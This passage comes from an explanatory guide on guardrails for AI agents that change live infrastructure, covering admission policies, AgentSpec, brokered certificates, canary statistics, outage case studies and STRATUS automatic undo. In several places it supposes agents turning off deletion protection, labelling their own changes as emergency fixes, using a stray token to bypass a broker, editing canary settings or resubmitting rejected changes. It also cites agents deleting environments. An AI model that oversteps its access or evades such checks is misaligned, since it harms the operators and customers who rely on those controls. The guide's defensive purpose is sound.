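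The last line of the pseudocode covers the case where the policy itself is broken, for instance because it contains a mistake or refers to something that no longer exists. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* describes a setting for this case, separate from the one for requests that violate the rule. If the shop chooses to ignore such errors, a broken policy lets everything through.

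Many companies use Open Policy Agent (OPA) for the same job. It is a separate program that receives a request as structured data, evaluates it against rules written in Rego, and returns a decision. OPA also works outside Kubernetes, so a team can apply similar rules to Terraform plans and cluster requests.

Under this rule, the server refuses the agent's change on both counts. The agent can resubmit with five copies and the old storage setting, and the sale goes ahead with less capacity than the agent wanted. The rule works because someone foresaw the problem and because it covers every way of making the change. The command `kubectl scale` changes the number of copies through its own address on the API server, so a policy that names only the database object will not check that change. Five copies could also be the wrong number for a reason that isn't in the request, such as a reporting system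 that fails when a fourth copy connects.

### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Some resources have a flag that makes the provider refuse to delete them until someone turns it off. AWS offers one for its hosted databases. It would have stopped the encryption change above when Terraform tried to delete the old database, even if nobody had read the plan.

However, an agent with permission to edit the database can switch the flag off, and it may do so to finish a job if it sees from an error message that the flag is blocking it. The protection holds only if the agent's account lacks permission to change the flag. The flag also protects only the resource as a whole, so it would not stop an agent from dropping every table in the database.

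With delayed deletion, the system accepts the request but keeps the data for a while, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Kubernetes can keep the disk behind a volume indefinitely after the volume's owner releases it. With that option, scaling to zero would still take the shop offline, but the orders would survive. The shop would also keep paying for unused disks, and the agent made its edit only to avoid that cost.

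### AgentSpec: rules inside the agent's loop

All these gates belong to the infrastructure. A team can also place rules around the agent itself, between the model's decision and the tool. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as the agent being about to run code; a check, which is a set of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply; and an enforcement, which is what happens then. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask a person, run a predefined action, or send the problem back to the model to reconsider. That last option leaves the decision with a model, so it is not a guardrail in the strict sense. For the shop, the trigger would be any call to the database tool, the check whether the call makes volumes deletable, and the enforcement to stop the agent.

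The main test gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions, but its detailed counts show that the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. For side-channel weaknesses, where a program leaks secrets through clues such as its timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged attempts and let 58 of the 333 through as harmless.

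Deleting sensitive files was the category most like the incidents in the previous section. The agent refused all 30 requests, so they didn't test whether the rules would stop such deletions.

AgentSpec did better with a household robot. It cut the robot's completion rate for hazardous tasks from as high as 79%, depending on the category, to zero, while the rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Self-driving software obeyed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they tested, which favoured AgentSpec. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the coding agent, they caught 87% of risky code. Some failed because they protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar files in the same directory. Evaluating a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds in runs that averaged 25 seconds,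 so speed is not a concern.

An AgentSpec rule checks the code that an agent is about to run, but not what the code will do. For instance, Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the command `rm` to detect file deletion. In the stock-options case, the script was supposed to delete files, and only the links made it harmful. Admission rules check every request that reaches the server, from any program, but without any information about the task behind it, so a team has reason to use both kinds of rule.

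### Replaying recorded traffic: SafeLink-Agent

So far no check has tried the change out. One way to do so without touching users is to record real conditions and run the old and new versions through the same recording. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLink-Agent*, apply this to video over Starlink, the satellite internet service. A video player chooses a picture quality for each few seconds of video. If it asks for more than the connection can carry, its buffer runs dry and the picture freezes. The program that makes the choice is an adaptive bitrate controller, and settings that suit a steady connection can fail badly when satellites change often. SafeLink-Agent has a language model repair the settings, and it tests each repair twice:

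1. It replays the current controller on a new batch of recorded connections. If more than 1% of sessions freeze for over ten seconds in total, or the worst 5% of sessions average more than that, a repair begins.
2. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, receives a summary of the failures and a list of the settings it may change. It returns a structured patch with a setting, a value and the conditions under which the patch applies. The system rejects unknown fields and values outside the allowed range.
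3. It replays the patched controller on the failing batch. For controllers that follow fixed rules, no more than 1% of sessions may freeze badly, at least one of the two freezing measures must improve, and the quality score may drop by at most 8%.
4. It replays the patch on 192 recordings of stable connections, the "regression memory". Here quality may drop by at most 2%, and the share of bad sessions may rise by at most half a percentage point.
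5. Only a patch that passes both replays becomes the new version. The system stores rejected patches with the reason, and the model sees them on its next attempt.

The table compares the accepted patches with the obvious alternative of using cautious settings everywhere. RobustMPC and BOLA are two established controllers.

| Controller | Settings | Sessions frozen over 10 s | Quality loss, test batches | Quality loss, stable connections |
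|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | Original | 2.60% | – | – |
| RobustMPC | Cautious everywhere | 0.23% | 2.35% | 0.60% |
| RobustMPC | Accepted patch | 0.40% | 1.68% | 0% |
| BOLA | Original | 0.63% | – | – |
| BOLA | Cautious everywhere | 0.23% | 7.84% | 8.05% |
| BOLA | Accepted patch | 0.40% | 1.24% | 0% |

The BOLA rows are the best argument for the second replay. Of the 1,734 test sessions, about 11 froze under the original settings, 4 under the cautious settings and 7 under the accepted patch. A check based only on the failure would have selected the cautious settings, which prevented three more sessions from freezing than the patch did but lowered the quality score by 8% for everyone with a good connection. The accepted patches did not reduce quality on stable connections, presumably because they take effect only under bad conditions.

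The amount of replay also matters. In one experiment, a RobustMPC patch passed a quick trial on a few recordings from each of four batches. It failed full replay on two of the four because 2.6% of sessions still froze badly.

The results are weaker evidence than the abstract suggests. It mentions experiments on "real Starlink networks", but the researchers replayed 537 hours of recordings from 2024 in a simulator and didn't change any viewer's player. For RobustMPC and BOLA, the results also seem to come from the same sessions that the system used to accept the patches, so they don't show how a patch would perform on later sessions. A patch can also improve on the old behaviour and still perform poorly. For three controllers based on machine learning, the test required improvement but didn't set an absolute standard. The average share of bad sessions, in which the video froze, fell from 39%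 but was still 9.8%.

The shop could replay yesterday's database queries on an isolated copy with the new settings, once for the busiest hour and once for a quiet one. A realistic replay is harder here than with video, where the recording stays realistic because the capacity of a satellite link barely depends on what one player requests. Customers retry after a database error and give up when pages are slow, and the replay would not reproduce either reaction. It might still show that reads are no faster with eight copies than with five. It would not expose the problem with the storage setting, because an ordinary day's recording does not include anyone scaling the database to zero.

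### When the check is out of date

A check describes the system at the moment the check runs, and the system can change before the agent acts. Suppose the agent confirms that copy 2 only serves reads and decides to restart it. Ten minutes later, copy 0 fails and copy 2 takes over the writes. If the agent then restarts copy 2, it interrupts every order. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents can widen the gap between the check and the action because a model takes time to work and an approval can take hours.

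A stale check in ordinary automation helped cause a very large outage on 19 October 2025. Amazon's DynamoDB database service became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* confirms the stale check's role and mentions no AI agent. The fault was in the automation for DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, kept producing new plans for which addresses to use, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

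That night one Enactor passed the check and then was unusually delayed. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one. AWS states that the check made at the start "was stale by this time". The cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to restore the DNS records, which took 2 hours and 37 minutes. The effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon. Checking the plan's age when writing it, or checking whether a plan was in use when deleting it, could have prevented this.

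The usual remedy is to make the check part of the write. Kubernetes gives every stored object a version number, and the server rejects any update that carries an old one. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. Jarmak describes a related method for agents, in which each worker that takes over a task receives a higher number and the target rejects anything that carries a lower one. Much like the slow Enactor, the replaced worker can't detect that it has lost its authority, so only the target can stop it.

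Version numbers detect changes to the object itself. They don't detect that traffic has doubled or that a backup has started, although either could make the same edit dangerous. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a system that makes such facts part of the permission. The agent holds no credentials and can only submit a proposal, which then passes through these stages:

- Software turns the proposal into a contract that names the target, what must be true before and after, and how to reverse the change. It attaches a fingerprint of the evidence, such as current metrics and the incident ticket.
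- A score adds up the blast radius, the extra privileges needed, the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of reversal and the uncertainty, each with its own weight. The score helps set the level of review. Restarting a replaceable program needs only policy checks, scaling needs a vote by several independent validators, and a firewall change needs a person as well. The system never lets an agent delete audit logs.
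- If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate that is valid for this contract, for a limited time.
- A separate program, the broker, holds the power to act. Just before it does, it checks the signature, the time limit, whether anyone has revoked the certificate, and whether the live system has drifted too far from the evidence. If it has, the broker refuses.

He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 contracts, five times each, on a single workstation with simulated cloud services. Typical times were about 2 milliseconds for policy checks and 185 milliseconds for the validators' vote. The system sent 68% fewer actions to a person than a queue that sends every action for human review, and it chose the same level of review as human experts 96.8% of the time. Its unsafe admission rate was 0.4%, which could mean two harmful changes with valid certificates each month at a company whose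 agents propose 500 changes a month.

The drift check would have helped with copy 2 if the evidence had recorded which copy took the writes. False evidence from a trusted source still gets through, as He and Yu acknowledge. The design also assumes that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, so an agent that found a forgotten token in a file could use it to bypass the broker.

None of the three research systems changed live infrastructure in its tests. Kubernetes policies and Terraform plans guard live systems every day, but that doesn't tell us how many harmful agent changes they stop. Bilal and colleagues found that, across the field, the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose but much less complete for those that change configuration.

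### Refusing changes to an unhealthy service

Another gate depends mostly on the state of the service rather than the details of the change. It blocks risky changes while health checks are failing, the burn rate is high, or the error budget is nearly gone, because a service in trouble has less room for another mistake.

A simple version compares the budget left with what the change could cost:

possible cost = share of users affected × minutes until the change is reversed

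Suppose the shop has used 35 minutes of its 43.2-minute budget for the month, leaving 8.2. A faulty database change would affect everyone and could use 15 minutes if reversing it takes that long, so the gate blocks it. A change to one of the four web Pods would use at most 3.75 minutes and can go ahead. The calculation leaves out anything that users don't feel immediately. The storage edit would score zero, because it does nothing until someone removes a copy. The PocketOS deletion would also have passed, since the service was still healthy.

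The health signal can also be wrong. Later in the DynamoDB outage, new machines entered service before their network settings arrived, and AWS's load balancers began failing health checks even though many of the machines behind them were fine. Automatic failover then removed working capacity until engineers switched it off. A gate that relied on those checks would have blocked changes to healthy systems.

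A more basic objection is that this gate can block the repair. Suppose the sale begins, the database cannot keep up, and failed requests use up the budget by noon. Adding copies is now the obvious fix, but the gate may block it because it is a database change to an unhealthy service with no budget left. That would prolong the outage.

The usual answer is to exempt mitigations, but this works only if the agent doesn't decide what counts as one. If it can label its own change a mitigation, the rule is no more binding than an instruction in its prompt. The shop could instead list the permitted actions in advance: add copies up to the policy's limit, return to the previous version, or move traffic elsewhere. The exemption could also require an open incident and expire after an hour. The agent could then increase the database from three copies to five, but the storage edit would have to wait until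 the service recovered.

He and Yu are stricter. During a severe outage, their system suspends automatic approval for the affected area, cancels unused certificates, and sends new proposals to a person. Emergency changes still go through the boundary, with narrower permissions, shorter time limits and a compulsory review afterwards, because an override that skips the boundary leaves no evidence of who acted or why. This protects the record but slows the repair and makes it depend on the broker. If the broker cannot fetch the latest list of revoked certificates, perhaps because the outage affects the network, it refuses all higher-risk changes, including scaling. Someone on the shop's staff therefore needs access that bypasses the broker, and He and Yu count emergency access among the remaining threats.

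A fixed list of allowed actions would slow some repairs that a good engineer would make at once. But no sensible list would include "delete and recreate the environment", which also sounds like a repair and is how the Financial Times described Kiro's action in the Cost Explorer case.

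## How is a change tested on a small share of users before it reaches everyone?

The checks in the previous section all happen before customers use the changed system. A canary test lets a few customers use it. The canary is a small part of the service that receives the change first, so that software can compare it with the rest before the change goes further. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the unchanged part the control and describes the method as an A/B test, the kind of comparison that websites use to choose between two designs.

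### One canary, step by step

Take the shop's lower memory limit again, which breaks the large exports that make up 1.5% of requests. Suppose the shop receives 100 requests a second. With a canary, the change would go like this:

1. A rollout tool starts one Pod with the new limit and one fresh Pod with the old limit. The four existing Pods keep running.
2. The load balancer sends 5% of requests to the new-limit Pod (the canary), 5% to the fresh old-limit Pod (the control), and the rest to the existing Pods.
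3. For a set time, the monitoring system records error rates and response times for each group separately.
4. The tool compares the groups. If the canary is clearly worse, the tool sends its traffic back to the old version. If the two look alike, the tool gives the new version a larger share and compares again. If the result is unclear, it holds the rollout where it is and a person decides.

The fresh control Pod keeps the comparison fair because the existing Pods may have been running for weeks with frequently used data already in memory, so they could outperform any new Pod, whatever its limit. Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* gives an example in which a canary and a baseline start together, run for an hour and shut down, and a separate tool compares their results.

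Step 3 works only if the monitoring system measures the two groups separately. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic. The service as a whole then fails 1% of its requests, which an engineer could mistake for ordinary noise, but a graph for each version shows the fault immediately. The shop's canary would add only 0.075 percentage points to the overall error rate (1.5% of 5%), which on its own is too little to set off even the slowest burn-rate alert. The measuring period also has to fit within the canary's run. An hourly error count for a 30-minute canary includes errors from before the canary began.

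A bad change uses less of the error budget in a canary than in a full deployment, in proportion to the canary's share of traffic. If a change makes every request fail and takes ten minutes to reverse, a full deployment uses 23% of the shop's 43.2-minute budget. A canary with 5% of traffic uses about 1.2%.

*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. The estimate appears in a post promoting a deployment tool that Google helped to build.

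### Rolling updates and blue-green switches

Two other release methods look similar but protect users less. A rolling update, the default in Kubernetes, replaces Pods a few at a time. A blue-green switch needs two complete copies of the service. One handles all the traffic while the other receives the change, and then the load balancer sends everyone to the updated copy.

| Method | Who gets the change first | What software compares | If requests start to fail |
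|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling update | A growing share of users, Pod by Pod | Nothing; new Pods only have to pass their readiness probes | The rollout continues |
| Blue-green switch | Everyone at once | The service before and after the switch | Traffic can return to the old copy immediately |
| Canary | A small share of users | Old and new versions at the same time | The tool withdraws the new version |

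A blue-green switch is easy to reverse, but it takes twice the machines. It also relies on comparing results before and after the switch, which Google considers risky. If a team switches on Monday morning, it compares a working day with a weekend, and the difference may have nothing to do with the change. Teams can instead move traffic between the two copies gradually, which makes the release a canary.

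Kubernetes doesn't reverse a rolling update that stalls. It only reports the stall, and `kubectl rollout status` exits with code 1 instead of 0. An agent that has moved on to its next task will leave the service partly updated. If the agent pauses the rollout, Kubernetes stops checking the progress deadline and won't report a stall.

The Kubernetes documentation suggests building a basic canary from two Deployments, one for each version. If traffic spreads evenly across Pods, one new Pod beside the shop's four old ones receives 20% of requests, which is a lot for a first test. To send the new Pod only 5%, the shop would need nineteen old Pods or a tool that controls traffic directly.

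### How Kayenta compares two sets of numbers

Kayenta is a free tool for deciding whether a canary is worse than its control. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, Google and Netflix developed it together from Netflix's internal system, and it works inside Spinnaker, a program for deploying software. For each metric, Kayenta collects a series of readings from both the canary and the control, such as the error rate in each minute.

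Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains what happens next. Kayenta applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which puts the readings from both groups in order and checks whether the canary's tend to fall toward one end. Because the test uses the order of the readings and not their size, one extreme minute has little influence. The readings also don't need to follow a bell curve. Kayenta flags a metric only if three things are true:

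- The 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference each way. If the canary seems 20 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −5 to 5. An interval from 8 to 32 counts as a difference, but one from 2 to 38 does not.
- The ratio between the canary's average and the control's exceeds a limit that the team sets, for instance 1.2.
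- The change is in a direction that matters. A team will usually want to know about a rise in errors but not a fall.

A canary's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and a team can give some groups of metrics more weight. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result. A team can also mark a metric as critical and set a limit for it. If the metric exceeds that limit, the whole score becomes zero.

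The test passes a change unless the readings establish a difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% when the team allows 20%, and the canary still passes because the readings vary too much. The noisier the metric, the easier it is to pass. A team that wants a more cautious rule for agents might pass a canary only if the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than, say, 5%. Noise would then delay good changes instead of letting bad ones through.

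### Fixed limits in Argo Rollouts and Flagger

Argo Rollouts is a Kubernetes add-on that replaces the standard Deployment with an object that can run canaries. Its simplest checks compare the service with a fixed limit, so they need no control. The main example in Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* raises the new version's share of traffic by 20 percentage points every ten minutes. Once the share reaches 40%, the tool measures the success rate every five minutes. After three readings below 95%, it cuts the new version's share to zero.

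These settings would not protect the shop. With the new limit everywhere, 98.5% of requests still succeed, so the check would pass at every step despite the broken exports. The example also measures the success rate of the whole service. If a new version failed one request in ten, the overall rate at 40% of traffic would be 96%, which passes. The rate would drop below 95% only at the next step, and by the third bad reading the new version would have about 80% of the traffic. Argo lets a team fix this by passing the new version's identifier to the query. The example is meant to teach the format, and teams are expected to choose their own numbers, but an agent that copied it to set up a canary would copy both weaknesses.

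A tutorial from EKS Workshop configures Flagger, a similar tool, to start at 5% of traffic, add 5 points at a time up to 15%, and check every minute that at least 99% of requests succeed. A single failed check triggers a rollback. If this check covered only the shop's canary, it would measure about 300 requests in the first minute, of which 4.5 would fail on average. The success rate falls below 99% if four or more fail, so the first check would have about a two-in-three chance of catching the fault.

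Some settings let a rollout continue without passing its checks. In Argo's dry-run mode, a metric can fail without stopping the rollout, and one line of configuration puts every metric in that mode. For blue-green switches, Argo can also be set to mark an unfinished analysis as successful after a time limit and move the traffic. Both settings have sensible uses, such as trying out a new metric. But as with deletion protection, the canary is a guardrail only if the agent's account can't edit these settings.

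### When the canary sends no data

A canary can be so broken that it stops reporting. The team's configuration determines whether the tool treats that as a failure.

| Tool | Setting | Result when a reading is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kayenta | Default | The metric drops out of the score; the canary fails if at least half of all metrics lack data |
| Kayenta | Metric must have data | The metric counts as failed |
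| Kayenta | Replace missing values with zero | The metric counts as zero |
| Argo Rollouts | Success condition only | The reading fails |
| Argo Rollouts | Separate success and failure conditions | The rollout pauses until a person decides |
| Argo Rollouts | Condition written to accept missing values | The reading passes |

The Argo rows apply when a query returns "not a number", for instance because it divided zero successes by zero requests.

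By default, Kayenta gives a canary a perfect score of 100 even if four of its ten metrics have no data, as long as the other six pass. For error counts, Spinnaker recommends replacing missing values with zero, because many systems report errors only when they occur. That is reasonable for a healthy service, but a canary that has stopped reporting altogether will also appear to have no errors. Requiring data for a second metric, such as the number of requests served, would distinguish the two cases.

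### How many requests does a canary need?

Small increases in the error rate take a long time to detect. Suppose 0.1% of the control's requests fail, the most that a 99.9% objective allows, and the new version raises this to 0.2%. At that rate the shop would use up a month's error budget in 15 days. The usual formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

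where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that a harmless change has a 5% chance of looking different by accident. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives about 23,500 requests in each group.

The times below assume that the shop receives 100 requests a second and that the control is as large as the canary.

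| Canary's error rate (control: 0.1%) | Requests in each group | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 78,400 | 22 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours | 78 minutes |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1.6% (the broken exports) | 580 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

The last row is approximate, because the formula is less accurate when it predicts only a few failures. Even so, a 5% canary would probably reveal the broken exports within minutes, while the burn-rate alert takes 58 minutes with every customer affected.

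These figures are consistent with the recommendations in Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* Spotify uses the canary stage to look for severe failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtler comparisons to later stages with more users.

A smaller canary isn't always safer. Detecting a subtle fault takes the same number of requests whether they arrive over 78 minutes or, in a smaller canary, over 6.5 hours. About 47 of those requests fail either way, roughly 24 more than normal. A smaller canary does reduce the harm from severe faults, because the delay in stopping them depends mostly on the monitoring system and the rollback. This is a good reason to start very small, check for crashes for a few minutes, and then widen the canary to look for subtler harm. Google also recommends such stages.

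The shop could shorten the test by using all its other traffic as the control. The canary would then need only about 16,000 requests, but the shop would lose the fair comparison with a fresh Pod.

Real canaries often need more time than the formula gives. The formula treats each request as independent, but one customer who retries a failed export ten times produces ten linked failures. Kayenta also works with readings over time, not individual requests. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings for each metric, which takes 50 minutes at one a minute, and advises teams to plan for analyses that last several hours. A canary that runs at 3 a.m. is also unlikely to show how the new version handles heavy load.

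### Twenty metrics and one false alarm

A team might want to watch everything, but every additional metric is another chance of a false alarm. If a change is harmless and a tool tests twenty independent metrics at 5% significance, the chance that at least one looks bad is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The real figure is usually lower because metrics are rarely independent. For example, slow requests tend to raise memory use and queue lengths together. Kayenta's stricter 98% confidence level lowers the figure to about 33% before the other two conditions apply.

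Kayenta's scoring also lets a change pass despite a single false alarm. If twenty metrics have equal weight and one fails, the score is 95, which still passes at the suggested threshold. If each metric has a 2% chance of a false alarm, two or more will fail in only about 6% of harmless changes. But the same scoring can let a harmful change pass. If failed requests are one of the shop's twenty metrics and the other nineteen look normal, the change with the broken exports also scores 95 and goes ahead. To prevent this, the shop would have to mark failed requests as critical, but then a false alarm on that one metric would stop a good change.

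Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, starting with those that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is less suitable because it can rise without affecting anyone. Too many false alarms lead engineers to ignore the canary or switch it off. A canary with 80% power to detect a doubled error rate will still pass one in five changes that double it, and an agent that resubmits a rejected change gets another one-in-five chance each time.

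### What a canary misses

A canary can only reveal faults that affect its own users while it runs. Suppose the shop has 20 wholesale customers and a change breaks an order form that only they use. If the canary is a random 1% of customers, there is an 82% chance that it includes none of the 20, and at 5% the chance is still 36%.

Slow faults can take longer to appear than the test lasts. If a new version leaks 10 MiB of memory an hour, a container that normally uses 300 MiB takes about three days to reach a limit of 1 GiB. During a 78-minute canary, its memory use grows by only 13 MiB, too little to trigger any sensible limit.

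Comparing the canary with the control is less reliable when they share parts of the system. They usually use the same database, so if the new version sends it a very slow query, both groups slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises checking absolute limits as well, such as the service's objectives. Argo's fixed limits are useful here because they apply regardless of how the control performs. A problem elsewhere in the shared system can also affect the canary more than the control, causing the tool to reject a harmless change.

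Some changes can't be limited to 5% of users. The shop has one database, so the setting that makes its volumes deletable applies to all of it or none of it. Teams can test such a change on a copy of the system that receives duplicates of customer requests and discards its answers. Google calls this traffic teeing. But a copy that shares anything with production can affect it, and Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers.

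Other harm doesn't appear in the metrics at all. If a change lets customers see each other's orders, the pages can still load quickly and without errors. Google notes that its calculation of a canary's risk leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

### Three changes that went everywhere at once

In 2025, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had three major outages between them. AI agents did not make the changes that caused them. Both companies already released new software in stages, but in each case the harmful change did not go through that process.

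Google's outage on 12 June began in Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are within a customer's quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, which the Google Cloud customer Ventrata reproduces on its status page, Google added a new quota check on 29 May and released the code region by region. The rollout went smoothly because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. Two weeks later, such a change arrived with blank fields. The data spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025). The staged rollout had tested the code only with the data that existed at the time. According to the report, the new check lacked a feature flag, which would have let Google switch the check on one region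 at a time.

Cloudflare's first outage, on 18 November, shows that a gradual change can still affect a whole network at once. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers were gradually updating permissions on a database cluster. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster produced a bot-detection file, which Cloudflare sent to its entire network. On the updated machines, the query returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the 200-item limit of the software that read it. The software failed, and websites around the world showed error pages.

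Because only part of the cluster had the update, some files were good and some were bad. The network kept recovering and failing, so the engineers at first suspected an attack. In this case the gradual rollout didn't limit the harm, and it made the cause harder to find. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and they rolled that change out gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned it off. For this they used a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds, and the switch exposed an old bug:

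- 08:47: the change goes out.
- 08:48: it has reached the whole network.
- 08:50: automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident.
- 09:11: engineers reverse the change, and traffic recovers a minute later.

The alerts worked well, but the change had already been live everywhere for two minutes when they fired. Most requests to the affected websites failed completely, and 25 minutes of total failure would use 58% of the shop's monthly error budget. If the same change had first gone to 1% of traffic for 25 minutes, it would have used about 0.6%.

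In December, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that configuration changes skipped the safeguards used for new software. Software releases went first to the company's own employees, then to growing shares of customers, and the system could reverse them automatically. By May 2026 the company had built Snapstone, a tool that gives configuration changes a gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback by default. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) predicts that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but the prediction comes from the company that built the tool.

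Cloudflare used the fast route for its bot-detection file because attackers change their methods quickly, and a file that takes hours to arrive protects fewer customers. The company has therefore added a protection that doesn't depend on a slow rollout. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one.

As with the shop's memory limit, the checks on a change depend on the route it takes. If deployments go through a canary but changes made on a settings page do not, an agent with access to both may well use the settings page because it is quicker. The shop would have to put a canary on every route that can affect many customers, or remove the agent's access to the routes without one.

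### When agents submit changes faster than canaries finish

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results, and they make the system's state harder for engineers to track. Each canary takes 78 minutes, so the shop can run 18 a day. If its agents submit 50 changes a day, 32 are waiting at the end of the first day, and the last of those won't start for about 40 hours. The backlog grows by another 32 every day.

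The shop could fit in all 50 canaries by cutting each to 29 minutes. At 5% of traffic, each would receive about 8,600 requests, enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.29% but too few to reliably detect a rise to 0.2%. Or it could keep the full sample and give each canary 14% of traffic, but a change that breaks everything would then harm nearly three times as many customers.

The shop could also test changes in batches of three, which would require only 17 canaries a day. But when a batch fails, the shop has to roll back all three changes, including any good ones, and work out which one caused the failure. Google prefers small releases for this reason.

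Software, unlike an engineer, can easily keep track of ten canaries at once, which removes one of Google's two objections to running them in parallel. The other objection, contamination, still applies. If the shop gives each canary its own group of customers, nobody receives two new changes together until both have passed, so a fault caused only by the combination would appear only after full release. If the groups overlap at random instead, two 5% canaries share 0.25% of traffic, and it would take 26 hours to collect 23,500 requests from customers who have both changes.

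Cloudflare runs releases in parallel. In one week in April 2026, it started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs customers' programs on its network. Each spread in waves, beginning with customers on the free plan, and the deployments often overlapped. A network of that size collects large samples quickly, which a small company can't do. Cloudflare doesn't report whether people or agents made these changes, so the deployments are evidence that overlapping rollouts are practical, but not that they work for changes made by agents.

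Dauginis and Chen argue in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that companies will need canaries more as AI writes more of the code. Their company, CloudKitchens, uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases. They hadn't yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection. Their argument concerns AI-written code that goes through a normal release. An agent that edits a live memory limit skips the human inspection, so the canary may be the first check that could catch its mistake.

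The shop could also run only one canary at a time. Agents would submit changes to a queue, and the rollout tool would accept a new one only when the previous canary had finished. Repairs during an outage would need to go first, and the tool could reject duplicates, since two agents may respond to the same alert. Each change's earlier checks would need to be repeated when its turn came, since they could be out of date by then.

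## Can a harmful change be undone automatically?

Some changes can't go through a canary, such as an edit to the shop's only database or a repair that has to reach everyone an outage affects. The remaining option is to make the change everywhere, measure whether the service got worse, and restore the recorded earlier state if it did. Software can do this well for much of a cluster's configuration, but it can't restore data that has no separate copy or take back emails and payments that have already left the company.

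### STRATUS: keep a change only if the system is no worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines automatic undo. It describes a research system, also called STRATUS, that repairs cloud services without human help. Of the system's four agents, one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one reverses those repairs. The first two cannot change anything.

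STRATUS describes the condition of the whole system with a single severity score:

µ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × SLA violations + w₃ × unhealthy nodes

Nodes are the machines in the cluster, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. A higher score is worse, and a complete outage scores infinity. STRATUS groups repair commands into transactions. The term comes from databases, where it means a set of steps that either all take effect or leave no trace. Each transaction goes as follows:

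1. The repair agent records the current state of the system, including its severity.
2. It runs its commands in order, up to a limit K, which the researchers set at 20.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the system has not crashed and µ is no higher than before, the repair agent keeps the result. Otherwise it tells the undo agent to restore the recorded state.

The limit of 20 comes from tests that varied the cap on an agent's total steps. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems in 3 steps and 54% in 10, and results levelled off after about 15.

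Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression (TNR), meaning that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value. It assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that every transaction has a limited length.

The proof uses induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that every later step preserves it. Let b be the severity when STRATUS detects the failure. At that moment µ equals b, so µ ≤ b. Now suppose that µ ≤ b at some later point between transactions. There are three possibilities for what comes next:

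- An agent reads logs or measurements. This changes nothing, so µ is still at most b.
- The repair agent finishes a transaction and keeps it. The rule in step 4 requires µ(after) ≤ µ(before), and µ(before) was at most b, so µ(after) is too.
- The undo agent reverses a transaction. The system returns to exactly the state it was in before, where µ was at most b.

All three cases leave µ ≤ b, so the same argument applies to every later step. The second case relies on having only one writer, because a second agent could change the system between the two measurements. The third relies on exact undo. The length limit stops a transaction from going on indefinitely and isn't needed for the inequality.

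### The undo stack

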